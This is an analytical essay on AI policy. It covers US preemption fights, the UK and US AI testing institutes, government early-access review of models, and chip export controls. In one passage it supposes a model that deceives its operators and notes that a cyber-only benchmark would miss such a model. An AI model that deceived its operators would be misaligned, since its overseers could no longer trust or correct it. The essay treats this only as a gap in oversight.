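Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks the coalition's breadth is also its weakness. Almost everyone opposed the 2025 moratorium because it threatened everyone's favourite law at once, but agreeing on what to accept instead is much harder. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he proposed that AI safety advocates accept preemption of some state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on frontier models. He expected voters to become far more interested in AI, but mainly because of jobs and children, and he feared that frontier safety would become a minor concern of a movement with other priorities.

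Suppose broad preemption leaves a union, a child safety group and an AI safety group each 10 points worse off (the numbers are invented). All three will fight it. If Congress adds a federal safety law worth 15 points to the AI safety group and nothing to the other two, the AI safety group comes out 5 points ahead while its allies still lose 10 each. If it expects to need those allies again and values their help at more than 5 points, it will refuse a bargain it would have accepted alone.

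The June draft met a similar reception. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan in Massachusetts. Leicht, in *The Flood*, complains that the ads left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One closed with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad" and thinks most of its members would never trade preemption for frontier safety. He concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the alliance on other issues have now seen what happens to someone who offers a compromise.

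Brad Carson, president of ARI, which rejected the draft, told Roll Call that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, in a field that moves fast and where Congress has usually been slower than the states. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also rejected the draft, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft did less for child safety and consumer protection than existing state laws.

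The draft would not have preempted state laws on the use of AI, so that comparison is not quite fair. In October, for example, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved. Unions have good reason to value that rule, and it would have survived the draft. But the line between developing and using a model is hard to draw. A state law against chatbots that encourage suicide concerns use, yet a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and it could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Opponents therefore had reason to expect the preemption to extend beyond its wording.

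The three-year limit made the offer less harmful than Carson's "generational mistake" implies, because states could have legislated again once the preemption expired, unless Congress renewed it. But three years is a long time in AI, and preemption is easier to renew than to pass for the first time, since companies would already have planned around it.

LawAI, a research institute, took a position between the two camps. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. That judgment seems about right on the merits, but it is unclear whether any coalition would support such a bill.

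Events since then have favoured the tactics of those who refused a deal more than Leicht expected. He had warned that Leading the Future could frighten congressional offices out of talking to safety groups and that safety donors could not match its money. But Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future in the race that mattered most to both, and Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left and few victories from the money it had spent. Waiting also improved the offer. Leicht had said in his first essay that safety advocates would need more than a federal copy of SB 53, and the June draft added independent audits. But refusing an offer only helps if a better one eventually passes, and so far none has.

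### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a moratorium on state AI laws with nothing in return is very unlikely. A Democratic bill would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will keep any law light. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although a federal standard is possible. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November.

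Three days later the National Governors Association set out six principles, drafted by a council led by two Democratic and two Republican governors. The association wants Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to work with states on national standards. It also wants independent safety reviews of advanced models, which goes further than SB 53. But as Stanciuc (2026) describes them in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, the principles make the federal government responsible for national risks from AI development and leave states to govern how AI is used and protect their residents.

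Governors could get most of what they asked for from a federal law that displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act but left their consumer and child protection laws in place. The June draft divides state laws in a similar way. The governors' defence of state authority has helped preserve the frontier laws, but they may be most willing to trade those laws away.

Around the start of December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to impose what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" on AI development. Bonta already enforces one frontier AI law and is now asking for a stronger one, which is how a defending constituency might begin to form. The bill would also regulate AI development, which the White House says states should leave alone.

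## Government AI testing institutes

Rules on AI development have little effect unless a government has people who can examine a model and tell what it can do. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this in November 2023. Both were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the two governments dropped the word "safety" and renamed them the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. They also have no statutes of their own, so ministers in London or the administration in Washington could close them without repealing a law.

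### Staff, money and legal basis

A Conservative government founded AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. It is a directorate of the science ministry, DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT gave it £66 million in 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That sum doesn't rise with prices, so if inflation runs at 2 percent, the 2029–30 budget will be worth about 16 percent less than the 2025–26 budget. DSIT reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has agreements with the major developers for access to their models.

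CAISI is much smaller than AISI, which has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign ones and is in theory responsible for coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, but no law sets out these duties.

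Both legislatures have discussed changing this. When asked in the House of Lords about giving AISI binding powers, Lloyd said that existing regulators should handle most AI systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's legislative programme for 2026 contained no AI bill (IAPP, 2026). That November, a committee of MPs from three parties listed the lack of a legal right to examine models among ten gaps in British AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) points out that a company cooperating voluntarily can still release a model before AISI has seen it.

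The American bill is further along. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032 and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would also establish CAISI in law.

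### What the new administration did to the American institute

The American institute took many of its original duties from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. NIST dismissed dozens of recently hired employees that winter, which was a particular danger to the institute because it was barely a year old. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its present name and complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new mission still included testing for security risks, but it was also to serve as industry's main contact in government and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

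CAISI's technical work changed less than its mission statement. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it still does the testing and research it did under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, is still its head of AI safety.

CAISI's political position got worse in 2026. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

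### Who benefits from the testing

British security agencies have probably gained the most. When Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, he announced partnerships with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). These agencies get expertise they would struggle to hire themselves. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, has served as AISI's interim director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

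AI companies get free testing and something to cite when they release a model. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI discovered, but none that CAISI did. A developer would rather learn of such flaws from AISI than from a hacker. But AISI appeals to companies partly because it can't stop a release. A company that welcomes voluntary tests may well oppose giving the testers power to demand access to a model, so its support could help an institute survive while limiting its powers.

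A government institute is both a customer and a competitor for the private firms and nonprofits that test AI models. The British task force that became AISI worked with several of them in 2023, including Apollo Research. AISI also provides its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, and outside testers build on it. But private evaluators can't easily sell tests that the government runs at no charge.

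These firms would gain far more from a law that required audits. The draft Great American AI Act would have made frontier developers hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The British committee wants independent checks of companies' safety claims and thinks Britain could export AI testing services. Under either plan, auditors would depend on the regime for much of their income, as EU certifiers may one day depend on the AI Act, but for now they have little income of this kind to defend.

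AISI's academic grantees also have a modest stake in its survival, since a researcher who loses one grant can apply for another. Few of the institutes' own staff would lose their careers if an institute closed, because AI companies want people with the same skills and pay them more. That also makes it hard for the institutes to keep good staff.

### Who spoke up for CAISI

The broadest recorded defence came before Trump returned to office. In an October 2024 letter, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law by the end of the year, but Congress didn't. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of large technology firms, organised the letter with the safety group ARI.

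In 2026 the most visible defenders were in Congress. In April a group of US House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work (US House members, 2026). In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). FedScoop reported in January that even the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had told a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

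CAISI's defenders may have defeated one threat. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, reports that Congress rejected cuts that would have gutted CAISI and kept its funding at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for this. CAISI also receives only about half a percent of NIST's budget, which members of Congress defend for many other reasons.

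Getting more money has been harder. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, thinks $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment. House rules cap what such a bill can authorise, according to Transformer. His Great American AI Act would also have authorised $100 million, but ARI, which had helped organise the 2024 letter, opposed the draft because it would have overridden state laws.

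### Early access, export controls and licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Officials drafted an order that would have made companies submit such models for review 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

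The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is formally voluntary for developers. Officials develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing. The agencies in charge must consult several officials, including NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

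Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version Anthropic sold to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the control on Fable as a ban on foreigners using it. A company can't readily check the nationality of everyone who uses an online service, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. It restored them on 1 July. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer concludes that the test results had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. Two of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to reopen access.

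On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. No single step amounts to a licence, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and can decide when the public gets it. Every developer has also seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank dislikes Trump, but *What Should Be Done*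 (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same view in June.

The description seems right, though the system rests more on a threat than on law. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that could support a permit requirement, and expects courts to block any attempt to impose one. Export controls do rest on a statute, which Congress wrote for other purposes and the government also uses to restrict sales of AI chips.

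### If a later president dropped it

A president could end this arrangement by revoking the order and leaving the export powers unused. AI companies would probably be relieved. OpenAI complied in June but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (RANE (2026)). Some in the industry even wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), presumably because those rules were written down. Large developers might come to like a licence that smaller rivals struggled to get, much as refrigerant makers liked allowances based on past market share. But they can't plan around an approval that depends on which adviser has the most influence with the president.

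The trusted partners have a better reason to defend the arrangement. A bank or power company that gets a model that is good at hacking a few weeks early can fix weaknesses in its systems before criminals have the same tool. It would lose that head start if everyone got the model at once. But developers can give chosen customers early access without a government programme, so the partners don't need this one.

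The NSA gains authority and an early look at the models, so it may have the largest stake in the programme. Its officials could argue for the programme in private, but they work for the president who would end it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was in the same position and had few outside clients to speak for it.

Supporters would also find it hard to go to court. The refrigerant makers could sue over a published regulation they had spent money to meet. This order states that it gives nobody an enforceable right, and the framework under it is secret. Secrecy also makes public support unlikely, because people can't value a safeguard they know nothing about.

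Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law that lets a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Conner therefore supports some government power over AI releases, but not in its current form.

### Did the new names save the institutes?

The institutes may have survived by shifting their focus from safety to security and standards, an explanation that fits the American case fairly well. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, considered the institutes the main success of early AI policy, because founding them met much less resistance than regulating companies. But he warned that the American institute was vulnerable because of its link to Biden's executive order. By changing its name and mission, the Trump administration could keep the staff and disown the policy.

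Other explanations for the institute's survival are about as plausible as its name change. Companies had asked Congress to protect it when it still had "safety" in its name. A $10 million office is also cheap enough for an administration to leave alone, and after Mythos, officials had a reason to want model testing under any label. The new name also did not protect CAISI's director or its right to publish.

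This reading is weaker for Britain, because nobody was trying to close AISI. Kyle said that the new name described what the team had always worked on, and that its work had never centred on free speech or bias. He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves, not just from people misusing them. AISI has kept working on that danger. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*,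 2026).

Other governments have changed their vocabulary in a similar way. In Seoul in 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety, and their institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. In December 2025, the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Germany's new institute is called an AI Security Institute. LawAI finds that the decision creating it refers mainly to cybersecurity, although one official has since suggested a broader role.

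The institutes' names matter less than which of their tests have users with a reason to defend them. CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June order's benchmark measures only cyber skills, so it would not cover a model that deceived its operators but was mediocre at hacking. The NSA therefore has good reason to defend the hacking tests, but much less reason to defend Christiano's work on whether people can control advanced AI. British agencies have similar priorities. If AISI had to make cuts, the Home Office would defend the team on crime, and the National Cyber Security Centre would defend the cyber tests. The prime minister is currently interested in research on controlling AI, but a successor may not be.

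## Export controls on AI chips

Before the Commerce Department used its export powers on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had used them since October 2022 mostly to keep advanced chips out of China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a large AI model, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The controls are probably the strongest tool the United States has for governing AI. But most of the companies that profit from them are Chinese, and the American companies they affect most directly want to sell more chips.

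### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and issues export licences. The first rules came out on 7 October 2022. They restrict access by China and other countries of concern to chips above set performance thresholds, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. For the most powerful chips, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence.

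The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800.

The 2022 rules also used the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips as a criterion. Nvidia slowed that connection in two chips made for China, the A800 and H800, and continued selling them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but whose fast memory made it good at running trained AI models. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese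 firms need to make their own AI chips.

BIS can change these controls quickly because the 2018 law behind them lets it issue a final rule without asking for comments first. The law also shields the agency's decisions from most lawsuits, so supporters of a chip control, unlike the refrigerant makers, can't realistically sue when BIS relaxes it.

### Tightened, loosened and tightened again

| Date | Decision | Direction |
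|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits on the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, requiring licences worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter |
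| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS would drop the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump's promise to allow H200 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three groups and broadly exempted the most trusted group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

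In between, the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to the subsidiaries they control, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register (2025)). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China, which had threatened to cut off rare earth metals. China can therefore retaliate against a control by harming American industries outside the chip business, which gives those industries a reason to want it relaxed.

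The current policy on sales to China dates from January 2026 and covers the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security now decides license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The seller must show that the export won't make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Chips with a total processing performance above 21,000, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, still face a presumption of refusal.

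The November rule, which covers chips outside China, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote access limits.

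### The substitute producers are in China

Nvidia lost more than anyone else. China brought in about 13 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. That April, the US government halted sales there of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders. In a sense Nvidia was the American substitute producer, since it sold the permitted replacement for its own restricted chips. But BIS kept restricting the replacements, and even a permitted one earned Nvidia less than the chip it replaced, so the company never had a reason to support the rule.

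Chinese chipmakers gained customers who had no better choice. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. The market research firm IDC put Chinese suppliers' share at about 41 percent in 2025, with 1.65 million AI processor cards. Roughly half of those came from Huawei, although Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had obtained a large stock of processors made in Taiwan before the United States cut off the supply, which may explain part of the difference. IDC counts weak and powerful cards equally, so its figures overstate how much of Nvidia's computing power the Chinese firms have replaced.

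DuPont could ask the American government for a faster end to CFCs because it was an American company with replacements to sell. Huawei would also benefit from a complete American ban, but it can't testify for one in Washington, and opponents of the ban would quote any support it gave. Its commercial interest can influence policy in Beijing instead. Even after the United States allowed H200 sales, Chinese buyers needed import licences from their own government. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, and that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The American controls may therefore have strengthened a constituency for Chinese import limits.

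In the United States, the cost of export controls on AI chips falls mainly on one company, Nvidia, while any gain in security is spread over the whole population. Nvidia didn't need partners to campaign against the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could make its case directly to the president.

### Officials against their own export agency

Under Trump, BIS has been closer to an opponent of the chip controls than a defender, although officials usually defend rules that give them authority. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Case-by-case review also gives an agency at least as much power as a ban does, because every seller must apply for approval. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

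Pressure to tighten the controls came from departments other than Commerce. Caputo and Curi (2026), citing six officials, report in *Scoop* that in May, August and November 2026 Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury and the trade representative argued for action, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Chinese developers, and Musk sided with the majority. The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

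When the rule finally appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen this before.

These officials did change the outcome, but policy feedback explains little of it. Their departments would worry about Chinese military power with or without chip controls. They had also failed twice that year. By November, however, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The rule followed within days.

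### Congress and the defence bill

Members of both parties objected whenever the administration allowed sales. In July 2025 the Republican chairman of the House committee on China wrote to Lutnick opposing the H20 decision, and 20 former officials and security experts also sent a letter. Neither letter stopped the sales. Within a week of the H200 rule in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would have let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales. Senate Democrats raised the issue again when Xi Jinping visited in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

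According to licensing figures the committee published in November, BIS had by May approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Few of these chips had reached China. In July Kessler called the quantity "very small" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026), and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

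Congress is now close to putting some of the limits into law. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got a version of the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on where exported chips end up, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, went in with it. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the final bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval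 the sponsors needed, and that the package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

A statute would protect the controls as the AIM Act protected the cuts in refrigerant supply, by taking the decision away from an agency that wants to relax them. But it would not affect H200 sales, and Bessent said in November that no further limits on the older chips were necessary.

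### Cloud firms at the front of the queue

The best attempt to give American companies a stake in the controls was the GAIN AI Act, which Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Chips were scarce, so this priority was valuable to companies building data centres. The Senate included the measure in its defence bill that October.

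Microsoft publicly endorsed the bill, and Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that it agreed. Both companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers, which may be why Amazon kept its support private. Nvidia replied that it never made American customers wait in order to supply foreign ones. Huang came to Washington in early December, met Trump and Republican senators, and called the bill worse than the diffusion rule. Congressional leaders left the bill out of the final text, and days later Trump announced the H200 sales.

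The cloud firms still got part of what they wanted. The January rule's conditions on American supply resemble those in the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American customers the first offer, whereas the rule requires the seller to certify, subject to a check by BIS, that no American customer is waiting for the chips. BIS did not present these conditions as a concession to the bill's supporters.

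The cloud firms would probably not do much to defend the controls themselves. Microsoft had opposed the diffusion rule, which limited its own data centres abroad, a few months before it supported the GAIN AI Act. It wanted chips. If Nvidia could make enough for everybody, priority for American buyers would be worthless, and the firms would have no commercial reason to care whether China bought the rest. The November rule may give them a more durable stake, because an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But they also lose Chinese customers under the rule, and it is too new for anyone to have had to defend it.

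AI developers have a different interest, since controls slow down their Chinese rivals. Anthropic has been the most outspoken. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but the sales went ahead. He made the comparison two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which suggests some conviction. He also believes that advanced AI is dangerous in the hands of authoritarian governments, and would presumably favour the controls even if they did not benefit Anthropic.

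### A share of the proceeds

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips it had just let them sell to China. For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging for a licence application, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that chips from Taiwan enter the United States, incur a 25 percent tariff and then leave for China.

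The government earns more with every licence it grants under this arrangement, whereas a ban would bring in nothing from these chips. If each H200 entered the country at $30,000 (an invented price), the government would collect $7,500 per chip, or about $6.6 billion on the 879,868 approved chips. An official who refuses a licence now gives up that revenue as well as offending the seller. The rules also created a small compliance profession, the American testing laboratories, but they would lose this work if the government returned to a ban.

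So far the revenue incentive looks weak. Even $6.6 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of annual federal revenue, and with so few chips delivered, the government has collected a small fraction of it. Bessent, whose department receives the tariff, was the leading advocate of the November rule. His position partly fits a revenue motive, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore pays the United States no tariff. Closing that route while keeping H200 sales open protects the income. But the security argument leads to the same policy, and no account of the November meeting suggests that anyone mentioned the money. The tariff's larger effect may be to weaken the argument for the controls, because it is hard to tell allies that a chip is too dangerous to sell to China while charging 25 percent for permission to sell it.

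### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang mainly argues that selling China somewhat older chips keeps it dependent on American technology, while cutting it off forces it to build its own chip industry. Caputo and Curi say this argument largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick. If he is right, the controls produce self-undermining feedback, because every advance by that industry makes them less useful and strengthens Nvidia's case for dropping them.

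The strongest evidence for this is that Chinese suppliers grew from very little to 41 percent of their home market in a few years. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company that chose Huawei over Nvidia got a worse chip and software its engineers didn't know, with no commercial benefit. The controls gave such companies a reason to switch. James wrote in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

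Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to replace American chips anyway, since it set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. They can also argue that if the controls were driving substitution, permission to sell the H200 should have slowed it, yet Beijing rationed the imports. The rationing is good evidence that relaxing the controls now will not restore China's dependence. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the controls in 2022, because by 2026 Chinese officials had watched the United States stop and restart H20 sales within three months and had good reason not to rely on it as a supplier.

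Unlike the market shares, the licence applications suggest that Chinese chips were not yet good or plentiful enough. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, about twice the number of cards that all Chinese suppliers shipped in 2025, though some of those requests may have been speculative. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. The limits on memory and chipmaking equipment also make it harder for Chinese factories to catch up, so the controls slow the switch to Chinese chips as well as encouraging it.

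Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would get 100 units of computing power a year, all from American chips. With controls it gets 40 in the first year, and the total rises by 15 each year as its own industry grows. China would then have 150 fewer units over the first four years than it would have had without controls, the same amount in the fifth year, and more each year from the sixth. Somebody who expects the most important advances in AI within four years would accept that result, while somebody who thinks about the chip industry in decades would not, even if they agreed on every figure. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, because nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without controls.

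## Building defenders on purpose, and the risks of doing so

The Democrats who wrote the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 deliberately tried to create defenders for it. The Act offered tax credits for clean power, electric vehicles and the factories that supply them. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) cites an estimate that the credits were worth up to $730 billion over ten years. The Democrats hoped that the investors, workers and districts that benefited would protect the credits from a later Republican government. A Republican government took office in 2025, and by July it had ended or shortened the credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles.

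Nobody has tried anything that large for AI, but several proposals would create paid roles under AI rules. The clean energy credits are the best recent evidence on whether this approach can work.

### Letters of support, then votes for repeal

No Republican in Congress voted for the Act, but most of the clean technology investment went to districts that Republicans represent. From the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2024, companies invested $289 billion in facilities that make or use clean technology, and the Clean Investment Monitor puts $223 billion of that, or 77 percent, in Republican districts. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* describes this distribution as politically intentional.

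At first the plan seemed to be working. Eighteen House Republicans had publicly opposed repeal in 2024, and in March 2025, according to ESG Dive, 21 signed a letter led by Andrew Garbarino of New York. They argued from energy prices, jobs and national security rather than leading with the climate (House Republicans, 2025). In May, 14 of them repeated their support in *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans, 2025). The clean power industry also lobbied hard. Its main association spent $3.8 million in the second quarter of 2025, more than seven times what it had spent in the first (Axios, 2025).

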